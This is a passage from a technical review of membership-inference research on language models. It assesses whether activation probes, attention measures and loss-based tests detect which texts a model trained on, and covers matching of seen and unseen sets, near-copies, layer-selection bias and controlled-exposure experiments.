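Another remedy is to train a new probe on a second model, as in the suggested repeat of the BBC test, but with a model that trained on neither set. The experimenter then doesn't have to know which clues matter, because both models receive the same texts. A suitable second model is hard to find, though. It should have trained on similar text but not on these texts, and Duan and colleagues note that collections gathered from the web naturally overlap. For a date split, the second model needs a cut-off before both sets. Such a model is usually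 older and weaker, so its probe may score lower just because its activations contain less information of any kind.

When Duan and colleagues tested Wikipedia articles from different periods, subtracting a second model's loss raised the AUC from 0.680, for the plain loss test, to 0.796. A possible reason is that the second model had trained on text from a different period, so its loss was also lower on one group than the other. A control model should have trained on all of both sets or none of either.

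Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, instead match texts by computer search. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and first collected unseen texts that had little overlap with that data. They then searched the training data for seen texts with the same total length and similar word frequencies, and also matched dates and text quality where they could. This partly corrects the bias that the overlap filter introduces, and their bag-of-words baseline has an average AUC of 0.50. However, the baseline measures only word frequencies, which the search had already matched, so it can't detect differences in word order or in how the texts develop an argument.

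The same limit applies to text-only baselines generally. They are easy to add to any experiment, but they give only a lower bound on how well the text alone separates seen from unseen examples. If a simple baseline scores 0.5, a better one might still score 0.6. For that reason, Wang and colleagues tried four ways of representing the text, including embeddings from a separate language model, and three classifiers on each. A baseline of 0.99 has a different problem, because it leaves too little room for any probe to show a benefit from exposure.

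The next table compares the text-only baseline with the best membership test in five of these designs. For OpenLLaMA, it uses Meeus and colleagues' description of the results, "near 0.5."

| How the sets were matched | Model | Text-only baseline | Best membership test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of the Pile, mild filter, no code | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 0.48–0.53 | 0.54 | Meeus and colleagues |
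| Before and after a moment in training | Pythia, up to 2.8 billion | 0.49–0.51 | 0.51 | Wang and colleagues |
| Papers from one month either side of the cut-off | OpenLLaMA | 0.53 | Near 0.5 | Meeus and colleagues |
| Inserted artificial texts, repeated 1,000 times | CroissantLLM, 1.3 billion | 0.54 | 0.70 | Meeus and colleagues |
| Computer search for similar texts | OLMo 2, 1 to 32 billion | 0.50 | 0.68 | Shi, Xiang and colleagues |

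In the first three designs, the membership tests do little or no better than chance, with clear exceptions only for text that the model saw very often and for particular kinds of text. The 0.68 on OLMo 2 is an average over nine kinds of data, and the high scores come mainly from collections of maths problems. The more effective tests average an AUC of 0.86 on those problems and 0.59 on everything else. The best test reaches 0.61 on ordinary pretraining text.

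Shi, Xiang and colleagues also made a deliberately mismatched version of their benchmark, which shows that a mismatch can hide a difference between seen and unseen text as well as create one. On mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUC of the loss test by 0.29, but it caused a 0.31 drop in the AUC of a test that adjusts the loss for the text's compressed size. For example, if the unseen texts are simpler than the seen ones, the model predicts them better and a loss test wrongly classifies them as seen. A poor score on unmatched sets is therefore not evidence that the model was unaffected by seeing the text in training.

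### The problem of near-copies

The main objection to random splits is that a held-out text may have near-copies in the training data. The model has then seen most of the text's content, and sometimes most of its wording, even though the text is labeled unseen. Duan and colleagues give this as one reason membership tests do so badly on the Pile.

Near-copies of unseen texts in the training data could greatly lower a probe's AUC. Suppose a probe detects exposure to the content perfectly, but 40% of the unseen texts have near-copies that leave the same trace as the text itself would. The probe ranks a seen text above the other 60% every time and above these 40% half the time, so its AUC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If every unseen text had such a copy, the perfect probe's AUC would be 0.5, the same as chance.

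Near-copies of seen texts make the unseen set more like the seen set, so with random assignment they can weaken a real difference but can't create a false one. Near-copies therefore can't explain why a probe beats chance on a random split. A score of 0.5 is harder to interpret, because the model may have no trace of the seen texts, or it may have a trace that near-copies also trigger.

Meeus and colleagues reply that overlap is a natural feature of text and that a useful test may have to handle it. Well-known quotations from a novel appear all over the web, so someone who wants to know whether a company trained on the whole novel needs a test that can distinguish this from training on the quotations alone. For that purpose, removing all overlap would make the benchmark easier than the real task. For an experimenter who wants to know whether the model has met a fact, however, a text with a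 near-copy in training belongs in the seen group. The labels then have to refer to the fact, which requires searching the training data. If the question is only whether exposure leaves any trace, inserted texts with no near-copies give the clearest answer.

Near-chance scores on single texts are also consistent with traces of training that are too weak to detect one text at a time. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership tests work on language models when the tester combines evidence from several documents. Wang and colleagues also mention later work that succeeded on pretraining data with a method that trains many comparison models and needs much more computation.

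Good matching matters more when a test combines texts, because small mismatches add up just as weak traces do. If a text-only score has an AUC of 0.53 on single texts, and the scores are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, the average score over 100 texts has an AUC of about 0.77. The February and March papers would be acceptable for testing papers one at a time, but not for pooling a hundred of them.

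### A checklist for seen and unseen results

1. Find out what "seen" refers to (the exact text, a near-copy, the fact or only the entity) and how the experimenters know. A search of the training data is much better evidence than a publication date.
2. Find out what decided which texts the model trained on. If it was a random draw, differences in the text are not a concern. If it was a date or a source, they are the first thing to suspect.
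3. Check that both groups went through the same collection, filtering, translation and formatting. A step applied to only one group can give away the label.
4. Look for a text-only baseline trained and tested on the same texts as the probe. The relevant figure is the probe's margin over that baseline, with its uncertainty. A margin over 50% means little.
5. Ask how strong the baseline was. A classifier that only counts words can miss clues that a language model would represent.
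6. See whether texts about the same story, or by the same author, appear in both the probe's training and test sets. Das and colleagues found that their BookMIA baseline fell from 0.914 to 0.803 when no author appeared in both.
7. Look for a test on another source or period. The best label-trained test in *OLMo-Detect* had an AUC of 0.68 on the kind of text it trained on and 0.61 on other kinds.
8. Look for the same analysis on a model with equal exposure to both groups. A probe that separates them there as well is probably reading the text.
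9. If the result is close to chance, check how much the unseen texts overlap with the training data before concluding that exposure leaves no trace.

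## What activations add on real pretraining data

On matched sets, tests that use only a model's output probabilities do little better than guessing. A model computes those probabilities from its last layer's activations, so the activations for all the tokens of a text contain at least as much information as the token probabilities. A good enough probe might detect traces of training that these tests miss.

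Unlike the loss test, a probe needs labelled examples, and these are hard to get for pretraining data. Experimenters can create them by training a copy of the model on some new texts and not on others. Or they can train the probe on part of a benchmark and test it on the rest, but then the probe also learns any feature of the text that correlates with the benchmark's labels.

### Training a probe on a fine-tuned copy

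Liu and colleagues, whose linear probe reads the last token's activation, create their own examples:

1. They collect 100 or 200 texts that the model can't have seen. Some are newer than the model. To get others, they show ChatGPT five texts from the benchmark and ask for new ones in the same style.
2. They label a random half as seen and fine-tune a copy of the model on that half, in one batch and for two passes.
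3. They run both halves through the copy and train the probe to tell them apart.
4. They apply the probe to the original model's activations for the texts they want to test.

Because the labels in step 2 are random, the probe can only learn what fine-tuning changed, not that old texts are the seen ones. Dates can still affect the result in step 4, because the benchmarks separate seen from unseen texts by date. If fine-tuning on a text shifts its activation in a direction that also reflects how much the model has learned about the people and events in it, the probe would give higher scores to articles about older events, even if the model was never trained on those articles.

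The table compares the probe's AUC with that of the best output-based test in each case.

| Test texts | Model | Best output-based test | Probe trained on new real texts | Probe trained on ChatGPT's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Pythia-2.8B | 0.655 | 0.698 | 0.694 |
| WikiMIA | OPT-6.7B | 0.658 | 0.681 | 0.662 |
| ArxivMIA | TinyLLaMA-1.1B | 0.548 | 0.571 | 0.592 |
| ArxivMIA | OpenLLaMA-13B | 0.559 | 0.600 | 0.603 |
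| PubMedQA, inserted once | GPT-2 type, 1.4B | 0.530 | – | 0.540 |
| CommonsenseQA, inserted twice | GPT-2 type, 1.4B | 0.500 | – | 0.519 |

The probe is ahead in every row, by at most 0.044. On ArxivMIA, its lead mostly disappears when false positives must be rare. At a 5% false positive rate, the probe finds between 6.8% and 8.6% of the seen texts, where guessing would find 5%. On OpenLLaMA, comparing the model's perplexity with a smaller model's finds 8.5%, more than the probe does.

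Liu and colleagues built the ArxivMIA benchmark from 2,000 abstracts in computer science and mathematics. The seen abstracts come from RedPajama, a public collection on which TinyLLaMA and OpenLLaMA trained, and the unseen ones date from 2024 or later. On the computer science abstracts, a test that divides TinyLLaMA's perplexity by the text's compressed size has an AUC of only 0.380. With 320 test abstracts in each group, chance would typically move the AUC about 0.02 from 0.5, so it doesn't explain this result. Training on a text doesn't normally make it harder to predict, so the groups must differ in some other way, which could also affect the probe's score.

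The wording of the prompt affects the AUC by about as much as the probe's lead. The experimenters put each text into the template "Here is a statement: … Is the above statement correct? Answer:". On ArxivMIA with TinyLLaMA, this template gave an AUC of 0.592, the highest of nine versions, while the bare text gave 0.543. The main results report the same 0.592, so the choice of template probably inflated that figure a little. The experimenters chose the layer and learning rate on a separate fifth of each benchmark, which is better practice. But that fifth is also split by date, so the procedure may favour a layer that reveals dates.

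The last two rows of the table come closest to matched sets. Other researchers had trained a model with benchmark questions deliberately inserted in its pretraining data, and the probe had to distinguish 1,000 inserted questions from 1,000 others from the same benchmark. The chance spread is about 0.014, so the score of 0.540 is probably better than guessing, while 0.519 may not be. The model saw each inserted question only once or twice, and Liu and colleagues call the performance unsatisfactory.

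They also tested whether a TinyLLaMA probe trained on one kind of text works on another. A probe trained on Wikipedia-style texts had an AUC of 0.743 on WikiMIA but only 0.518 on ArxivMIA. A probe trained on abstracts had an AUC of 0.732 on WikiMIA and 0.571 on ArxivMIA. If the probes had detected a general trace of exposure, they should have transferred in both directions. The seen and unseen texts in WikiMIA may differ so much that many probes separate them to some extent, whatever they learned to detect.

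### One probe for every layer

Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues train their probes directly on benchmark labels. They average the activations of all n tokens in a text at layer l:

A_l = (1/n) Σ a_l(t_j)

where a_l(t_j) is the activation of token t_j. They then train a separate small neural network on each layer's averages, using 80% of the texts, and test it on the other 20%. They repeat this three times with different samples, average the results and report the layer with the highest AUC.

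The probe's WikiMIA test set has only 50 seen and 50 unseen texts. The probe's AUC of 0.99 would vary by about 0.01 between test sets of this size, so its lead of 0.003 over the text-only baseline is negligible.

On other date splits, the probe scores well above the text-only baselines, with 0.93 against 0.80 on Temporal Wiki and 0.86 against about 0.75 on Temporal arXiv. The gap could reflect exposure during training, but a stronger text-only classifier might also reach 0.93.

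Several details suggest that the probes mostly detect features of the text itself. Even on the smallest model in the GPT-Neo family, which was trained on the Pile, the probe scores 0.887 on Temporal Wiki. That model's 125 million parameters leave little room to retain individual articles from an 800-gigabyte collection. For the Pythia models, probes on date splits work best at early layers, around the third to fifth, where activations are still close to the individual words. This layer pattern is only weak evidence, because later layers work best in GPT-Neo.

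Some of the labels are also wrong for these models. ArxivMIA takes its seen abstracts from RedPajama, a 2023 dataset, but Pythia and GPT-Neo trained on the Pile, from 2020, so they can't have seen abstracts written in between. Yet the probe scores 0.842 on the computer science abstracts, compared with 0.673 for the method of Liu and colleagues on a model that did train on RedPajama. Wrong labels should lower the score of a probe that detects exposure, but not one that detects dates or subjects.

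### From the lightest to the strictest filter

The MIMIR benchmark of Duan and colleagues allows a better test. It has three overlap filters: the lightest limits shared 13-word sequences to 80%, the middle one limits them to 20%, and the strictest limits shared 7-word sequences to 20%. The AUCs below are for Pythia-12B and include output-based scores that Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues quote from Duan and colleagues.

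| Type of text | Best output-based test, lightest filter | Probe, lightest filter | Probe, middle filter | Probe, strictest filter | Best output-based test, strictest filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.578 | 0.570 | 0.590 | 0.690 | 0.677 |
| Web pages | 0.582 | 0.600 | 0.601 | 0.660 | 0.644 |
| PubMed Central papers | 0.559 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.980 | 0.792 |
| arXiv papers | 0.555 | 0.577 | 0.606 | 0.800 | 0.787 |
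| Generated maths problems | 0.514 | 0.600 | 0.746 | 0.950 | 0.927 |
| Hacker News | 0.549 | 0.584 | 0.594 | 0.690 | 0.604 |
| GitHub code | 0.690 | 0.770 | 0.910 | 0.930 | 0.908 |

The model is the same in every column, and the filters apply only to the unseen texts. The rise in the PubMed score from 0.57 to 0.98 must therefore come from the choice of unseen papers, not from a stronger trace of the seen ones.

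The PubMed score jumps only when the filter counts 7-word sequences, which include stock phrases such as "there was no significant difference between the". The lack of such phrases can then identify an unseen paper from its text alone, just as the lack of a standard licence can identify an unseen code file. Having fewer near-copies among the unseen papers could also make a real trace easier to detect, but the middle filter already excludes papers that share many 13-word sequences with the training data, and it doesn't raise the score.

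The results with the lightest filter are the most informative, except for code, where a text-only baseline also beats chance. On the other six types of text, the probe averages 0.585 and the best output-based test averages 0.556.

### What picking the best layer adds

If activations contained no trace of exposure, and nothing in the text gave away the label, a probe's AUC would average 0.5. Its standard deviation over random test sets would be

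√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

for m seen and n unseen test texts. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues use 1,000 texts of each kind for these datasets and test on a fifth of them, so m and n are both 200. The result is √(401/480,000), or about 0.03.

That spread is for one probe, but the reported figure is the best of 36, one for each layer of Pythia-12B. The paper doesn't describe separate data for choosing the layer, so the best layer was apparently chosen and scored on the same test texts. The highest of 36 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.12 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.029, the best of 36 useless probes would therefore have an average AUC of 0.56.

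Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and the 36 layers behave like fewer independent ones. Averaging three repeats also reduces the noise, but how much it helps depends on whether the experimenters choose the best layer before or after averaging. The table shows the expected AUC when there is nothing to detect, assuming the repeats are independent.

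| Number of effectively independent layers | Best layer chosen in each repeat, then averaged | Repeats averaged first, then best layer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 36 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Subtracting a bias of 0.02 to 0.06 from the average of 0.585 leaves roughly 0.53 to 0.57. This correction is crude because picking the best layer inflates the average less when some layers really are better than others. With the same filter, the text-only baseline scores 0.48 to 0.53 on text other than code. So these probes may detect a small trace of exposure, or none.

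The probe's lead of 0.03 over the output-based tests is no larger than the possible bias. The probe also learned from 1,600 labelled texts, while the output-based tests had no labelled training examples. A fairer comparison would train the same small network on the text's token probabilities and choose the probe's layer using a third set of texts. If the probe on activations still did better, the activations would contain useful information that the probabilities don't.

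In another experiment, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues compare training texts with held-out texts from Magpie, a collection of instructions. Their model accepts both images and text, so they paired every text with a black image. The image encoder never receives the text, so its activations can't reveal whether the model trained on it. The encoder's best layers still have AUCs of 0.510 and 0.520 on the two model sizes. The layers that process the text have AUCs of 0.572 and 0.552, about the same as the probes under MIMIR's lightest filter.

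### Attention patterns

In *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) look at how a model distributes its attention. Each layer has several attention heads. For every token, a head computes weights that add up to 1 and determine how much information the token takes from itself and each earlier token. They hypothesize that these weights are more concentrated and change more consistently from layer to layer when the model was trained on the text.

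One set of measures compares each head's attention weights with those of the corresponding head in the next layer. One example is the change in the average position to which a token attends. If a token gives weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to positions 1, 2 and 3, the average position is 2.6. If the weights in the next layer are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it is 2.0, a shift of 0.6. Another set measures how much the weights change when the experimenters delete some tokens, replace some, or put an unrelated text in front. The experimenters train a small neural network on all these measures and test it by five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the texts serves once as the test set.

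Zaree and colleagues make opposite predictions about the effect of these edits. In one place, they expect larger changes for seen texts, because an edit turns a memorised text into an unfamiliar one. Elsewhere, they expect seen texts to be more stable. The classifier can use a difference in either direction, so a high score doesn't confirm either prediction.

On 32-token WikiMIA texts, the layer-to-layer measures reach an average AUC of 0.990 across five models, again about the same as the text-only baseline. Zaree and colleagues don't report a text-only baseline of their own.

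They also use MIMIR but don't name the filter. It was probably the strictest one, because their perplexity test scores 0.88 on GitHub code with Pythia-6.9B. That is close to the loss test's score on Pythia-12B under the strictest filter (0.878) and well above its score under the lightest (0.678). If so, the text-only scores from the strictest version are the right comparison.

| Type of text | Text-only baseline, strictest filter | Layer-to-layer attention, Pythia-6.9B | Attention after edits, Pythia-6.9B |
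|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.580 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| GitHub code | 0.860 | 0.89 | 1.0 |
| PubMed Central papers | 0.783 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| arXiv papers | 0.730 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The layer-to-layer scores are only 0.03 to 0.06 above the baseline. The scores after edits are much higher, but they are hard to interpret. With Pythia-1.4B, each of the three edits alone gives about 0.62 on Wikipedia and 0.92 on GitHub, while all three together give 0.74 and 0.99. If three tests have normally distributed scores and are completely independent, their combined AUC is

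Φ(√3 · Φ⁻¹(AUC))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.70 for Wikipedia and 0.99 for GitHub. The reported result for Wikipedia is higher than that, and the results for the other six types of text are all within about 0.02 of the formula. Three small edits to the same text should give overlapping information, so it is surprising that they combine as well as independent tests would. The paper doesn't explain this, and the result needs an independent repeat before anyone relies on it.

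The experiment with deduplicated training data may also be evidence that the classifier doesn't detect a trace of exposure. After duplicates are removed, the model sees some texts less often, which should weaken any trace they leave. But the AUC changed by no more than 0.02 on GitHub and Hacker News. Zaree and colleagues conclude that removing duplicates offers little protection against their test. Another explanation is that the classifier never depended much on exposure. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because texts that had no duplicates would be unaffected either way.

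### Models trained and not trained on the same corpus

Comparing two models on the same texts avoids the problem of matching texts, provided that the models are comparable. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this in *Inner-Probe*. They ran eight kinds of text from the Pile through BERT, which had not trained on the Pile, and through GPT-type models that had. They then plotted the output of several layers using UMAP, which reduces long vectors to two-dimensional points. Some points formed elongated paths in the GPT-type models but not in BERT. *Inner-Probe* concludes that hidden states contain richer information about texts from a model's training data.

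The comparison can't support that conclusion, because BERT differs from GPT-type models in more than its training data. It processes text in both directions and is trained to fill in missing words, while GPT-type models are trained to predict the next token. Either difference could change the shape of the plots. The evidence is also purely visual, with no measure of how path-like the points are. A better test would use two models with the same architecture and size, only one of them trained on the Pile. Running held-out Pile texts through the GPT-type models would also help, since the elongated paths might appear for those texts too.

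*Inner-Probe* mainly aims to identify which part of the training data influenced a text. In one experiment, its probe assigns each passage to one of eight authors whose books are in the Pile. On original passages, the probe is 98.5% accurate, and a fine-tuned BERT classifier that sees only the text is 98.1% accurate. On passages that GPT-Neo wrote in imitation of the books, the best version of the probe reaches 80.7% and BERT 72.7%. The activations seem to help with the imitations, but all eight authors are in the training data, so the experiment tests author recognition rather than detection of exposure.

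### How much one text leaves behind

Estimates are cleaner when the seen and unseen texts come from a random split of the same dataset. In *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. They used LiRA, the output-based test that Carlini and colleagues had developed for smaller models. LiRA requires many reference models, each trained on a different random part of the data, so that some have seen a given text and others haven't.

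The reference models give two distributions of the loss on that text, one with exposure and one without. The test then computes

Λ = p(L | seen) / p(L | unseen)

where L is the target model's loss. Suppose that the loss averages 2.9 in models that saw the text and 3.0 in those that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.88, Λ is about 2, so the observed loss is twice as likely if the model saw the text. The comparison is specific to each text, which solves the problem that some texts are easier to predict than others.

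Even with this advantage, the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, and many classifications of individual texts were too unstable to distinguish from a coin flip. If exposure shifted every text's loss by the same amount, an AUC of 0.7 would correspond to a shift of about 0.74 standard deviations. So the effect of training on a text is typically smaller than the ordinary variation between models trained on different random samples. This shows that a weak result on matched text isn't just due to a crude test. Probes could still do better because they can use more than the loss, and larger models may retain more.

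For comparison, Ji and colleagues reported 80% accuracy for headlines. If the two groups are the same size and their scores are normally distributed with equal spread, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.88. Under the same assumptions, an AUC of 0.7 corresponds to 64% accuracy, and the probes' average AUC of 0.585 under the lightest filter corresponds to 56%.

News headlines may leave a stronger trace than the average document, because hundreds of websites can report the same event. A probe for the event could then do better than a probe for one exact text, but this would need to be tested on matched headlines. Even for ordinary text, no published work seems to have tested an activation probe on a completely unfiltered random split. An experimenter could run that ordinary-text test by training probes on Pythia's activations for documents from the Pile's training and test portions, and choosing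 the layer on separate data.

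## Experiments that control what the model has seen

In *Fresh in Memory* (ICLR 2026), Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) controlled what their models saw and when, which researchers testing a finished model cannot do. They fine-tuned the models on invented names in a known order. Using only the activations, a linear probe could distinguish names seen early in fine-tuning from names seen late with over 90% accuracy. The paper is probably the clearest evidence that exposure itself changes activations. However, most of its results concern exposure to an entity, and the result for exact texts is much weaker.

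### Random names in a known order

The experiment starts from a database of 16,000 famous people. A pretrained model already knows a lot about Cleopatra, so the experimenters replaced each name with a random three-token string, the same one in every text about that person. One training text asks "When was sjdhf born?" and gives the answer "1st century BC". Each person has four such questions, on matters like birth, occupation and nationality, which makes 64,000 training texts. The procedure was as follows:

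1. Divide the people into six groups of roughly 2,600.
2. Fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B on the first group for five passes, then on the second group, and so on to the sixth.
3. Give the final model a question that it never trained on, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", for every alias, and record the activation at each layer and token.
4. Train a logistic regression to separate two of the groups using 80% of their aliases, and test it on the other 20%.

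The model trained on all the aliases, but the probe trained on only 80% of them, so its score on the other 20% can't come from memorising which alias belongs to which group.

The test questions are identical except for the alias, and a random string like "sjdhf" doesn't indicate whether it appeared in the first stage of training or the last. A difference between the groups' activations must therefore come from the weights.

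A probe could detect the kind of person an alias refers to instead of the time of training. After fine-tuning, an alias leads the model to facts about a real person, and the probe could use those facts if the first group happened to contain more ancient rulers and the sixth more film actors. To check this, the experimenters fine-tuned a model on all six groups mixed together from the start. That model learned the same facts about the same people, but the probe's accuracy was 50%.

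### Why the 50% scores matter

Two other checks also gave 50%. In one, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the probe on activations from a model that had not been fine-tuned. Outsiders seldom have a control this good, because it requires a model of the same design and strength that has seen none of the aliases.

In the other check, they shuffled the labels. If the probe had still scored well on withheld aliases, there would have been a mistake in how they split or scored the data.

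They also trained probes at every layer and token, which gives 16 × 15 = 240 combinations for a typical test question, so some will do well by luck. With about 1,040 test aliases, the accuracy of a useless probe has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The best of 240 independent useless probes would reach about 54%, so this kind of luck can't produce 90%.

A probe doesn't always drop to chance on a model without the relevant training. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained probes to distinguish passages that a model can recite, such as the opening of a common software licence, from paraphrases that it can't. They tested each probe on a passage it had not trained on. Because any two wordings differ somewhat, they also measured how well a probe separates one set of paraphrases from another, and subtracted that accuracy:

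gap = accuracy(memorised vs paraphrase) − accuracy(paraphrase vs paraphrase)

With seven passages, the average gap across the layers of Pythia-70M was 0.323, compared with 0.188 in an untrained model of the same design with random weights. More than half of the gap in Pythia-70M may therefore come from the wording rather than memorisation. Pretraining also seems to contribute, since the random model's gap is largest in the first layer and gone by the last, while the pretrained model's gap peaks at 0.643 in the fourth of six layers. But the experimenters wrote the paraphrases themselves, so the wording the model trained on was not chosen at random.

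Rupa and Andy also removed the probe's direction from the activations at that fourth layer. The gap fell to 0.161, but the model could still recite the passages almost as well as before. Recitation therefore depends little on whatever the probe detects in that layer.

### The recency direction

| Test in *Fresh in Memory* | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| First against last group, random strings as aliases | over 90% |
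| First against last group, aliases such as "prickly cyan mouse" | about 80% |
| First against last group, Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned with LoRA | about 85% |
| First against last group after 30 further passes over mixed data, random strings | about 63% |
| The same, aliases such as "prickly cyan mouse" | about 60% |
| Which of two stages contained an exact question | about 60% |
| Mixed data from the start, no fine-tuning, or shuffled labels | 50% |

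LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The effect also appeared in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Probes did worse on neighbouring groups than on distant ones, and worse on the first two groups than on the last two.

The experimenters then averaged the activations of each group, which gives six vectors c₁ to c₆. The difference between the first and last averages defines a direction, and the position of group k along it is

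s_k = (c_k − c₁) · (c₆ − c₁) / |c₆ − c₁|²

The formula puts the first group at 0 and the last at 1 but doesn't fix the order of the four groups in between, which would be right by chance once in 24 times. The groups lined up in training order in all four fine-tuning runs, each with its own random aliases. The direction is an average over only two of these runs, but the groups in the other two lined up along it as well.

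The lines from the four runs are also roughly parallel. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the direction may already have existed in the pretrained model. That is possible, but the directions might be similar simply because all four runs started from the same weights and used questions about the same kinds of facts. The effect is also a small part of what the activations contain. In one run, the plane that best captures the differences between the six averages accounts for only 1.13% of the variation among individual activations.

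The experimenters saved a copy of the model after each stage to see where unseen names fall. Groups that the model had not trained on yet were at one end of the line, and the most recent group was at the other. By the fourth stage, the first group had moved back to where the unseen groups were. A different direction, running from never-seen to seen groups, separated the first group from the unseen ones and also put the seen groups in training order. The difference between known and unknown names that earlier work found in activations may therefore be part of the same pattern. The paper reports these positions for group averages and doesn't report how accurately a probe separates seen names from unseen ones.

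When the experimenters trained the model again on one of the six groups, as a seventh stage, that group's average moved to the recent end of the line, so its position doesn't mark when the model was first trained on those names. Some of the other groups moved with it, and in some cases their order reversed. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of five also moved it further towards the recent end. The paper's conclusion calls the pattern a timestamp, which seems too strong, because either heavy or recent training could put a group near the recent end.

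A simple recency explanation doesn't fit the mixed-data result either. After 30 passes over all six groups shuffled together, the model had seen every name equally recently, but the probe still separated the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but don't resolve it. They suggest that the difference persists because it doesn't interfere with the task, so nothing pushes gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, to remove it.

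### The exact question

The main figure of over 90% comes from new questions about names the model had seen in training. The probes did equally well when the experimenters replaced five passes over four texts per person with one pass over 20 different texts, so the effect doesn't require repeating exact texts.

A separate experiment comes closer to testing whether a model can tell that it has seen a query. The model was trained in two stages, and every person appeared in both, but with different questions in each. For example, the first stage might include a question about when sjdhf was born and the second a question about sjdhf's occupation, with the order reversed for another alias. The probe's task was to identify, from the model's activations for a training question, which stage had contained that question. Familiarity with the name could not help, because every name appeared in both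 stages.

Accuracy fell to about 60%, and after mixed training the signal disappeared. If the probe's scores are normally distributed with equal spread in the two groups, 60% accuracy corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64. That is only a little above the average of 0.585 for probes on pretraining text under MIMIR's lightest filter, even though fine-tuning on a small dataset should leave a much stronger trace than pretraining.

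This experiment doesn't compare seen questions with unseen ones either, since the model had trained on all of them. If each fact had only one wording, as in the paper's main dataset, the experiment also can't distinguish seeing the exact question from seeing the fact. It does show that a strong signal for an entity can occur alongside a weak one for a particular text about that entity.

### Balancing activation size and confidence

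The probe might depend on something simpler than training order, such as recently learned names producing larger activations or making the model more confident about its next word. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this on a model fine-tuned in two stages. At the last token in layer 13, activation vectors had an average length of 15.43 for the first group and 16.14 for the second. If the lengths are normally distributed, a threshold on length would classify about 62% of the names correctly, so a probe could make some use of length. At another token, both groups averaged 11.31, yet a probe had an accuracy of about 70%.

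They then balanced six statistics of the activations at once, including length, maximum value and standard deviation. They divided the range of each statistic into bins, so every name fell into one cell of a six-dimensional grid. If a cell contained 40 early names and 10 late ones, they kept 10 of each. A probe trained on the remaining names can't gain much from the six statistics, alone or in combination. Because the procedure discards a lot of data, they compared this probe with one trained on an equally small random sample.

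Balancing reduced accuracy more than random sampling did at only two or three of the last ten tokens. They then balanced seven statistics of the model's output, such as the entropy of its next-token prediction, which is high when the model is unsure. This reduced accuracy somewhat more, but at the same few tokens. Finally, they had the model write 20 continuations from each token and balanced measures of how uncertain and varied the continuations were. At most tokens, this reduced accuracy by several percentage points.

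Simple differences in size or confidence therefore explain part of the effect but apparently not most of it. The experimenters couldn't explain the rest, and they concede that both training order and the difference between seen and unseen names might reflect some notion of confidence. The balanced statistics describe the model's response to a question like "What does sjdhf mean?" and don't directly measure how well it remembers when sjdhf was born. A model usually remembers recent training better, so the probe may be detecting how much the model can recall about a name.

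The result is also limited to models with at most 8 billion parameters, artificial data, and exposure controlled through fine-tuning. Each stage trained the model on only one group of names, so the probe may be detecting the effect of that block of training. Pretraining normally shuffles its texts, so it has no such blocks. The paper leaves open whether the direction would emerge in a model trained from scratch. After extra fine-tuning, the model could also name the stage of a withheld alias with 79.8% accuracy, but there is no evidence that it uses this information without such training.

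Experiments can also randomly choose which ordinary documents a model sees. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) describes models fine-tuned for one pass on random subsets of 16 text collections. A test that divides the loss by the text's compressed size had done well on date splits, but it did no better than chance on these models, even though fine-tuning on so little text should make exposure easier to detect.

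### How many copies a membership test needs

Some researchers have inserted texts at random during pretraining, which takes far more compute. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with book passages, biographies and test questions added. The researchers randomly chose whether each of these texts appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first removed 7,540 web documents that matched any of the texts, so near-copies should be rare.

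The table gives the AUC of the best of four membership tests, all based on output probabilities, for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The unseen texts are those not drawn for training.

| Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.545 | 0.620 | 0.813 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| Artificial biographies | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.897 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
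| Questions from MMLU, a knowledge benchmark | 0.580 | 0.731 | 0.943 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A text is barely detectable after a single copy and almost always detectable after 64. These counts apply only to this model and amount of data. The same number of copies left a weaker trace in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion, and the 8-billion-parameter models memorised texts after fewer copies than the smaller models did.

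Detection required many more copies in CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) inserted artificial sequences into books in its training data. For 100-token sequences, the best test had an AUC of 0.55 after 10 copies, 0.64 after 100 and 0.75 after 1,000. For 25-token sequences, the AUC was only 0.56 after 1,000 copies.

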